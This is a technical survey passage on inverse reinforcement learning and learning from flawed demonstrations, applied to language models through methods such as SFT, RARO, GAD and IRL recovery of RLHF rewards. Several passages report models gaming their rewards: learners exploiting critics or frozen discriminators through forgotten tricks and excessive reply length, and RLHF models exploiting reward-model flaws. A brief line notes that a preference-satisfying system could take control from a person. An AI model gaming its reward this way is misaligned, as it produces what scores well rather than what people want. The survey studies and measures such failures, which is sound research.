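No amount of observation can separate mistakes from preferences without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many pairs of planner and reward produce the same one. These four all fit the driver who always speeds:

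| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for speeding, 0 for keeping to the limit |
| Anti-rational (picks the worst option) | −1 for speeding, 0 for keeping to the limit |
| Indifferent (speeds whatever the reward) | 0 for everything |
| Rational, except for underestimating the risk | 1 for the time saved, −1,000 for a crash |

The first two rewards in the table are exact opposites, yet nobody could tell them apart by watching the driver. Every possible reward fits every possible behaviour, because the reward can always be paired with a planner that ignores it. The first reward is also the ideal support reward that RED approximates, and it fits the behaviour perfectly because it counts every habit as a goal.

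Amin and Singh reduced the ambiguity about a rational expert's reward by watching the expert in more environments. That doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A 2017 theorem shows how much harm can result. A policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Whatever policy an agent follows, there is some reward that fits the person's behaviour and that, if it is the true reward, makes the agent's regret at least half of the largest possible.

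### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that fit the person's behaviour together generate that policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The indifferent pair is just the policy's program plus a few bits for a reward of zero, so it is about as short as a pair can be. The pair in which every habit is a goal is nearly as short.

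A planner and reward function that people would find reasonable probably take longer to describe, because the description has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, so the policy alone doesn't determine them.

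Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture. It could be disputed, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might already contain something like goals and biases. But even then, simplicity would not single out the right reward, because reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right pair has a one-character name, but only if they already knew the right pair.

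Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would rule out pairs in which one of them is trivial, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the habit pair in others could still meet the requirement. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward would also still fit the behaviour equally well.

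### Adding evidence and assumptions

Evidence about how a person thinks can help us infer what they want. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that almost nothing can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests he has the better hand.

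She takes the same action in both cases, but her reward for winning in the second is the exact opposite of her reward in the first. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which explanation was right, but only if they knew which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

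This makes the result less discouraging than it sounds. Even a weak assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the anti-rational driver, though it doesn't settle whether the driver enjoys speed or misjudges the risk. An observer could ask the driver to estimate the risk, or see whether the driver slows down after reading accident statistics. But this evidence is useful only if the observer assumes that the driver answers honestly, or that better information leads to better choices.

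### Doing better than the expert

Christiano raises a similar problem in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. In the "easy goal inference problem", an AI system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open, and real systems have far less data and computing power.

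The problem matters for AI alignment because people hope that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than human experts. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better, the system needs a model of errors that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard, which Christiano calls "the main affair". A simple error model may be enough for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

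Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a system trying to satisfy an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

In the same series of posts, Steinhardt and Evans describe how ordinary modelling errors can lead to wrong conclusions about values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes full information may infer that the person wanted a walk. In another example, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model with the right goal could be correct every day, but a few small errors elsewhere in the model would make it look worse than the wrong one.

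They also simulated someone who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. One learner modelled the person as rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that finishing the task was worth less to the person than the effort. When the person did the work, the model explained the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A second learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future. It never gave a high probability that the person didn't care about the task.

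### How wrong the assumed model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors in the assumed model of the expert IRL can tolerate. They considered finitely many states and actions, and a learner with unlimited data. One standard model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to

exp(β Q*(s, a))

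Here Q* is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and β controls how consistently the expert picks better actions.

The theorem for this model guarantees that the learned reward has the right optimal policies if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best action in each state is also the most common one. The exact frequencies don't matter. For example, if an expert chooses the best of three actions 40% of the time, the worst 35% and the middle one 25%, the learner wrongly ranks the worst action above the middle one but still finds the best policy. The guarantee no longer holds if the most common action is a mistake, as it is for the speeding driver.

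Ranking all policies correctly is harder. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality or the maximum entropy model can still do it if it misjudges how random the expert is, but not if it is wrong about the expert in any other way. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert can't tolerate any error in that assumption.

Assuming the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics also removes the guarantee. If someone is indifferent between 1 unit of reward now and a larger reward 100 steps later, the later reward must be 2.7 units with a discount factor of 0.99, but 7.5 units with a discount factor of 0.98. The speeding driver is an example of wrong dynamics, because the learner assumed a different crash risk from the one the driver acted on.

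Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that nearly correct values would give nearly correct results, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that this need not be true. On their scale from 0 to 1 for the distance between rewards, the learned reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics. This is because rewards that fit the same behaviour can be far apart when either the discount factor or the dynamics change, and the true reward can't be close to all of them.

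Small errors in estimating the expert's policy can cause similar trouble. Two policies can be almost identical even though the distance between their underlying rewards is nearly 1. A learner with a finite set of recordings can only approximate the expert's policy, so the reward it infers may be far from the true one even if its model of the expert is right.

These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards could exclude them. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

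### Learning the expert's biases

If nobody can write down the right model of errors, a computer might learn it from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with simulated experts in 14×14 grid worlds. Seven squares had positive or negative rewards, and moves sometimes went in the wrong direction.

There were six kinds of expert, each with and without random noise. One was optimal. The others gave in to nearby temptations, planned around their own future temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated how likely their moves were to succeed. The overconfident expert resembles the speeding driver because it underestimates the risk of ending up on a dangerous square.

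Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the expert's planner, then searched for the reward that made the network reproduce each observed policy. One version trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. The other version was given no rewards but assumed that the expert was close to rational. It first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the expert's policies.

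For comparison, they trained the same network assuming the expert was optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and also tested an exact planning calculation instead of a network. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward an agent got by planning with the inferred reward.

| Expert | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
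|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Gives in to temptation | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Optimal, with noise | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

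On average, learning the biases worked better than either fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues stress how much the network's inaccuracy reduced performance. With the optimal expert, the exact planner got 98%, compared with 87% for the network that learned from known rewards. But the exact planner did badly with most of the noisy experts, probably because it assumed almost no noise. The study doesn't show how well an exact planner would have done if it had assumed the right amount of noise.

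The scores may also understate the harm of wrong assumptions. An agent can do well in these grid worlds by finding the best square and staying there, and even a biased expert often reveals where that square is.

When the version without known rewards skipped the initial training on optimal behaviour, the agent got only 3% of the possible reward. Yet this version was better at predicting the optimal expert's moves after the walls had changed, with 72% correct compared with 64%. More accurate prediction did not lead to a better reward, which supports Christiano's argument.

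*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) infers rewards without modelling the planner. It trains a network to predict rewards directly from recorded behaviour, using tasks whose rewards are known. The network came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

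Such a network can allow for systematic mistakes. If the training data include many drivers who speed even though they value safety, the network can learn that speeding is compatible with valuing safety. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that the method approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided that new behaviour resembles the training behaviour. It still requires the true rewards for the training tasks, which researchers know when they tell people what to aim for, but not when they are trying to find out what people value.

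A bias can even be useful if the learner understands it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with a different reward in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimistic person risks heading for the larger one, so their choice shows the learner which reward that is.

### Combining several flawed experts

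Another approach limits how much return people's mistakes can lose, instead of modelling the mistakes themselves. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) develop it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Someone declares the most return that each expert might be losing, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every expert stays within that limit.

Suppose the learner in the driving example knows everything except the cost of a crash. Someone declares that the speeding driver loses at most 1 unit per trip, so a crash can cost at most 1,000. A second driver, declared to lose at most 0.2 units, obeys the speed limit but takes a detour that wastes 0.2. If a crash cost less than 500, this driver would lose more than 0.2, because not speeding would add to the loss from the detour. The cost must therefore be between 500 and 1,000. For any cost in that range,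 the best choice is to take the direct route at the legal speed, which neither driver did.

Kim and colleagues proved that demonstrations from a sufficiently varied group of experts are enough to identify rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if none of the experts is close to optimal. They also constructed datasets on which their method's error is close to zero while maximum entropy IRL and methods based on ranking the experts remain wrong. Maximum entropy IRL tends to give higher rewards to whatever the experts do often.

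The results depend on the declared limits. A limit of 0.5 for the speeding driver would exclude the true cost of a crash. The same limit for the second driver would allow costs as low as 350, so speeding might be the best choice. Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case approach, which can use the same kind of limit, could still favour taking the direct route at the legal speed, because that would lose at most 0.3 units, whereas speeding could lose 1.

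Other recent work tries to model the person more accurately. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in attention from behaviour. People attend to some features of a task more than others, so in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) a robot requests extra demonstrations aimed at particular features. It assumes that the person's attention changes between the original and extra demonstrations but the reward stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose behaviour changes as they learn, such as a new driver who gradually discovers how risky speeding is.

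Researchers who train robots by behavioural cloning more often try to judge the quality of the demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that when several people provide demonstrations, removing the worst ones can significantly improve the policy. According to *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), such filtering wastes data, and reweighting the remaining demonstrations still teaches the policy their harmful parts. It instead uses flawed data at only some of the noise levels on which a diffusion policy trains. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses a value estimate trained on retries to reduce the weight of segments that contain mistakes.

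Adversarial methods can also learn a weight for each demonstration during training. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) mentions this option but addresses a different flaw, which is that the robot's body can't perform some of the demonstrated motions. The method uses experience to estimate which motions are feasible.

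Judging the quality of a recording requires a standard of success. Mistakes are easy to identify when a person drops an object and has to pick it up again. The speeding driver is much harder to judge, because 499 of every 500 trips end without a crash.

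## Language models trained on expert answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers often train it on recorded answers from people or stronger models, which is another case of learning from demonstrations. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics add that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning, because it trains the model to give each recorded token a high probability, given the recorded text before it.

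### What changes when the environment is text

Language models avoid some of the difficulties of robotics. Their dynamics are known and deterministic, so a model can practise without a simulator and without breaking anything. Tokens come from a finite list, so the exponential errors that Simchowitz and colleagues found with continuous actions don't arise. The dynamics also never change, so nobody needs a reward that works under different dynamics, though people may want one that works for new questions or other models.

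Compounding error remains because the model always continues the expert's text during SFT, but in use it continues its own, including its mistakes. Practice may also help less than it does in the corridor. A robot that strays into cell 1 can walk back to cell 2, but a text state contains everything written so far, so a model that has written a wrong token can correct itself in the next sentence but can't return to a state from the recordings.

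*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy environment in which 10% of actions go wrong. Practice raised the agent's success rate by over 11% when it could undo a mistake, but the gain was much smaller and within the margin of error when it couldn't.

The model also decides when to stop, by producing an end token, so the sign of the reward affects the length of its answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that a GAIL learner can avoid negative rewards by stopping at once. With positive rewards, their learner often wrote to the maximum length, and the quality of its summaries fell. Adding the SFT loss to the GAIL loss helped prevent this.

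The learned reward is still ambiguous, and AIRL's solution doesn't work for text. AIRL requires the reward to depend only on the state, but a text state includes the latest token, so this restriction doesn't exclude any rewards. Text also fails AIRL's decomposability condition, because two texts are linked only if they are identical except for their last token.

### A critic that compares two answers

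In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) aim to train models to reason on tasks where no program can check the answer. Their data contain questions and expert answers, but not the experts' reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can train a model to produce such answers directly. But if the model reasons first, computing the probability of the expert's answer requires summing over every possible line of reasoning, which is impractical.

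They therefore learn a reward r for answers and train the model on it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The best policy for a question q is then

π(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) · exp(r(q, a)/β) / Z(q)

Here a is a complete answer, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum entropy model with π_ref as its starting point. The reward update is also familiar, raising the reward of expert answers and lowering that of the model's own answers.

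In the RARO method, the reward comes from a critic, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At first, the critic received one answer at a time and classified it as the expert's or the learner's. As the learner improved, the verdicts became close to random guesses, and the reward became very noisy. In the final version, the critic receives the expert's and the learner's answers to the same question and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

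| Verdict | Critic's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the learner's answer | 0 | 1 |

The two mathematical tasks use these values, which make a tie the critic's best choice whenever its confidence is below 55%.

In each round, the same language model writes 16 answers to each question and then, as the critic, compares each one with the expert's. Half of the critic's training pairs come from the current round and half from earlier rounds. A single update then trains the model in both roles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes answers with above-average reward more likely.

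Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 provided the expert solutions. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 mathematical problems. For poetry, the experts were poets published by the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than the original. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, of wins against the original poem.

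| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 17.2 | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

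RARO beat SFT on every task, but much of its advantage comes from reasoning before answering. On Countdown, its score rose from 33% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61% with 4,096, while SFT stayed at 41% whatever the limit. The DeepMath data include worked reasoning, which the researchers removed for all methods, so the comparison doesn't show how RARO would do against SFT trained on full solutions.

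The mathematical tasks are also easier for the critic because it can call a tie when the learner's final answer matches the expert's. Comparing the two answers therefore comes close to checking whether the learner's is correct. Poetry is a better test of learning without a checker, although the only judge was another language model.

A GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input if training succeeds, but RARO's critic was still useful after training. When the 7B model generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 58% to 68%.

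When the researchers removed the store of old answers, the learner exploited the critic by cycling through tricks the critic had forgotten. The critic's reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps. Eventually, the critic rated everything a tie and learning stopped. Accuracy on DeepMath with the smallest model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, no better than SFT. Even with the store, rewards oscillated during training on poetry, and the critic's preferences could differ greatly between training steps.

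### Copying GPT-5's style from its replies

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use a similar method to train a small model on the replies of a larger one. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose replies are available but whose token probabilities are not. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator that gives each reply y to a prompt x a score C(x, y). This score can be any number, unlike the probability D in GAIL. The discriminator minimises

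−log σ(C(x, y_teacher) − C(x, y_student))

where σ converts the difference in scores to a probability between 0 and 1. If the teacher's reply scores 2 points higher, the discriminator gives it an 88% chance of being the teacher's, and the loss is 0.13. The student's reward is the score of its own reply.

In the first pass through the data, the student learns by SFT while the discriminator learns to tell the student's replies from the teacher's. The two then train against each other for two more passes. Without the discriminator's initial training, the method lost its advantage over SFT, because the discriminator's feedback was too poor to be useful.

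The researchers used 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o wrote its own reply to each test prompt and scored the student's reply against it. The table gives the average scores on held-out prompts from the same source. The numbers in brackets are the average reply lengths in tokens.

| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
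| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 (334) | 47.6 (329) | 48.1 (372) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 (329) | 49.7 (320) | 50.3 (395) |

The teacher scored 51.7 with 329 tokens. GAD beat SFT for every student, and the largest student slightly outscored the teacher. On three other sets of prompts, SFT often brought little or no improvement, while GAD still helped. In almost all comparisons, human judges preferred GAD's replies more than half the time. The SFT student scored lower even though it shared more short phrases with the teacher.

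Some of GAD's lead may come from the length of its replies. Its students wrote 13% to 33% more than the teacher they were trained to imitate, and GPT-4o was told to score level of detail, among other qualities.

When Ye and colleagues froze the discriminator, the student also exploited it through length. After about 300 steps, its replies reached up to 1,300 tokens. Mu and colleagues saw the same kind of failure when they froze a discriminator for character motion. When the discriminator kept training, Ye and colleagues saw no such collapse over thousands of steps. However, they reported only versions of each model whose replies had an acceptable length, which could hide milder forms of the problem. *SODA* (2026), which proposes an alternative that uses fewer computing resources, criticises GAD for severe instability and prohibitive memory use.

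### Inverse reinforcement learning as an addition to SFT

Wulfmeier and colleagues avoided a discriminator in most of their experiments. They used IQ-Learn, which learns long-term values directly, and rewrote its objective as SFT with an extra penalty. Averaged over the expert's tokens, the loss is

λ (v(s) + log π(a | s) − γv(s'))² − log π(a | s)

The last term is the ordinary SFT loss. The expression in brackets is a reward made up of the logarithm of the policy plus a shaping term, the form that Cao and colleagues derived for a noisy expert. The penalty therefore keeps the implied rewards small and ties each token's probability to the change in value from one state to the next. With λ = 0, only the SFT loss remains.

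The method doesn't generate text during training, so it takes little longer than SFT. For the smallest model, one update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL, which also needs about as long again to generate text. On English-to-German translation, the method raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 32.3 to 34.6. Gains on summaries and school mathematics were smaller, but the outputs were also more varied. GAIL worked on the smaller family of models only when training started from an SFT model, and was very hard to stabilise on the larger family.

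Nobody knows the true reward behind a human translation or summary, so Wulfmeier and colleagues measured how well the total learned reward of a generated text correlated with the usual score for its task. The rank correlation reached 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations. It reached only 0.17 for correctness in mathematics, so the reward barely separated right answers from wrong ones. For plain SFT, the correlation was close to zero on every task. The learned reward was consistently informative only if training included some of the model's own text.

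An SFT model nevertheless contains a reward that can be used for training. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that SFT is a special case of the kind of learning IQ-Learn does. They used the SFT model to compute a reward for every token, relative to a baseline, and then trained the model further on that reward. The resulting model consistently beat the SFT model on instruction-following tests. Their approach is similar to one of the loop-free methods, which uses the logarithm of a cloned policy as the reward.

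### Rewards for steps of reasoning

When the expert data include reasoning, a learner can try to infer which steps are good. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a classifier that gives each token a probability D and uses AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D). It leaves out the policy's probabilities and the shaping term, which AIRL relies on to separate the reward from the dynamics.

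They also changed which solutions the classifier learns to tell apart. Its positive examples are the expert's solutions and any model solution that reaches the same final answer. Its negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number. The classifier can't succeed by recognising the expert's style, because similar writing appears in both sets.

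On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 3B model's accuracy rose from 31% when every solution by the model counted as negative to 56% with the new labels. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 with the deliberate errors. When the expert's answer is right, comparing the model's final answer with it works much like an external checker, though Fanconi and colleagues say that their method needs none.

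The experiments covered three models and three sets of questions, and compared rewards given for every token, every 15th token or only the last one. The best version beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set. The gain was largest on GSM8K, where a 7B model scored 85.8% with a reward for the last token only, compared with 70.1% for SFT and 89.0% for training with a real answer checker. With a reward for every token, the same model scored only 38.4%. More frequent rewards expose the learner to more of the classifier's errors, and the learned reward sometimes rose while accuracy didn't.

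Since no true reward for reasoning steps was available, the researchers checked whether the learned one was useful for two other purposes:

- **Choosing among 16 solutions.** Picking the one with the highest reward was better than picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points. The largest gain was for the model that had scored 38.4%.
- **Finding a mistake.** The researchers put one error into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With a reward for every token, the drop was within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 32% by chance.

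The second check is easier than finding natural mistakes because the inserted errors were of the same kinds as those in the classifier's training data.

### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

IRL can also be applied to a trained language model to find out what its training rewarded. Many chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, for example by writing long answers because they tend to score well. In experiments, researchers can choose the reward and then test whether IRL recovers it.

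In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered rewards from two small models, of 70 and 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic language. They looked for a reward that scores each model's text after this training above its text before, by a clear margin. The recovered reward separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the reward used in training. New models trained on the recovered reward did as well as or better than the original ones on tests of toxicity.

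But the researchers made the task easier by pairing non-toxic outputs of the trained model with toxic outputs of the original one, so the examples already differed in the quality the method was meant to recover. An auditor who didn't know what a model had been trained for couldn't select examples this way.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model before and after RLHF without that selection. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the formula for RARO's best policy applies here too, and it can be solved for the reward:

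r(x, y) = β log(π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

If RLHF makes one answer three times as likely and another half as likely, then with β = 1 the first answer's reward is log 6, or about 1.79, higher than the second's. In practice, the researchers need only samples from the model before and after RLHF. They train a network to score one answer from the trained model above several from the original.

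The recovered reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the known one in every setup. As a second check, the researchers trained new models on the recovered reward, and these won between 48% and 52% of their comparisons with the original RLHF model. They then split the reward into simpler features and looked for those that were unusually active in answers known to exploit the reward. These features identified such answers with over 90% precision, and training against them reduced the exploitation. This method still requires someone to supply examples of the exploitation.

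Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same model, and they don't claim to recover the original exactly. Their problem is still easier than inferring what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann objected that nobody knows how a person turns goals into behaviour, but RLHF uses a known training algorithm, although real training only approximates the formula's ideal policy.

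### No random-network reward for text

A brief literature search found no method that trains a language model on RED's reward or any other estimate of the expert's support. The closest match, *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (2022), applies random network distillation to written descriptions of what an agent sees, but to encourage exploration rather than imitation.

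A support reward for text would have to generalise to states absent from the expert data, since two long answers almost never pass through the same states. It would also have to stay reliable while the learner is trained to maximise it, which GAD's frozen discriminator did not. A fixed reward could still work, though, since SMP's frozen diffusion model works for character motion.
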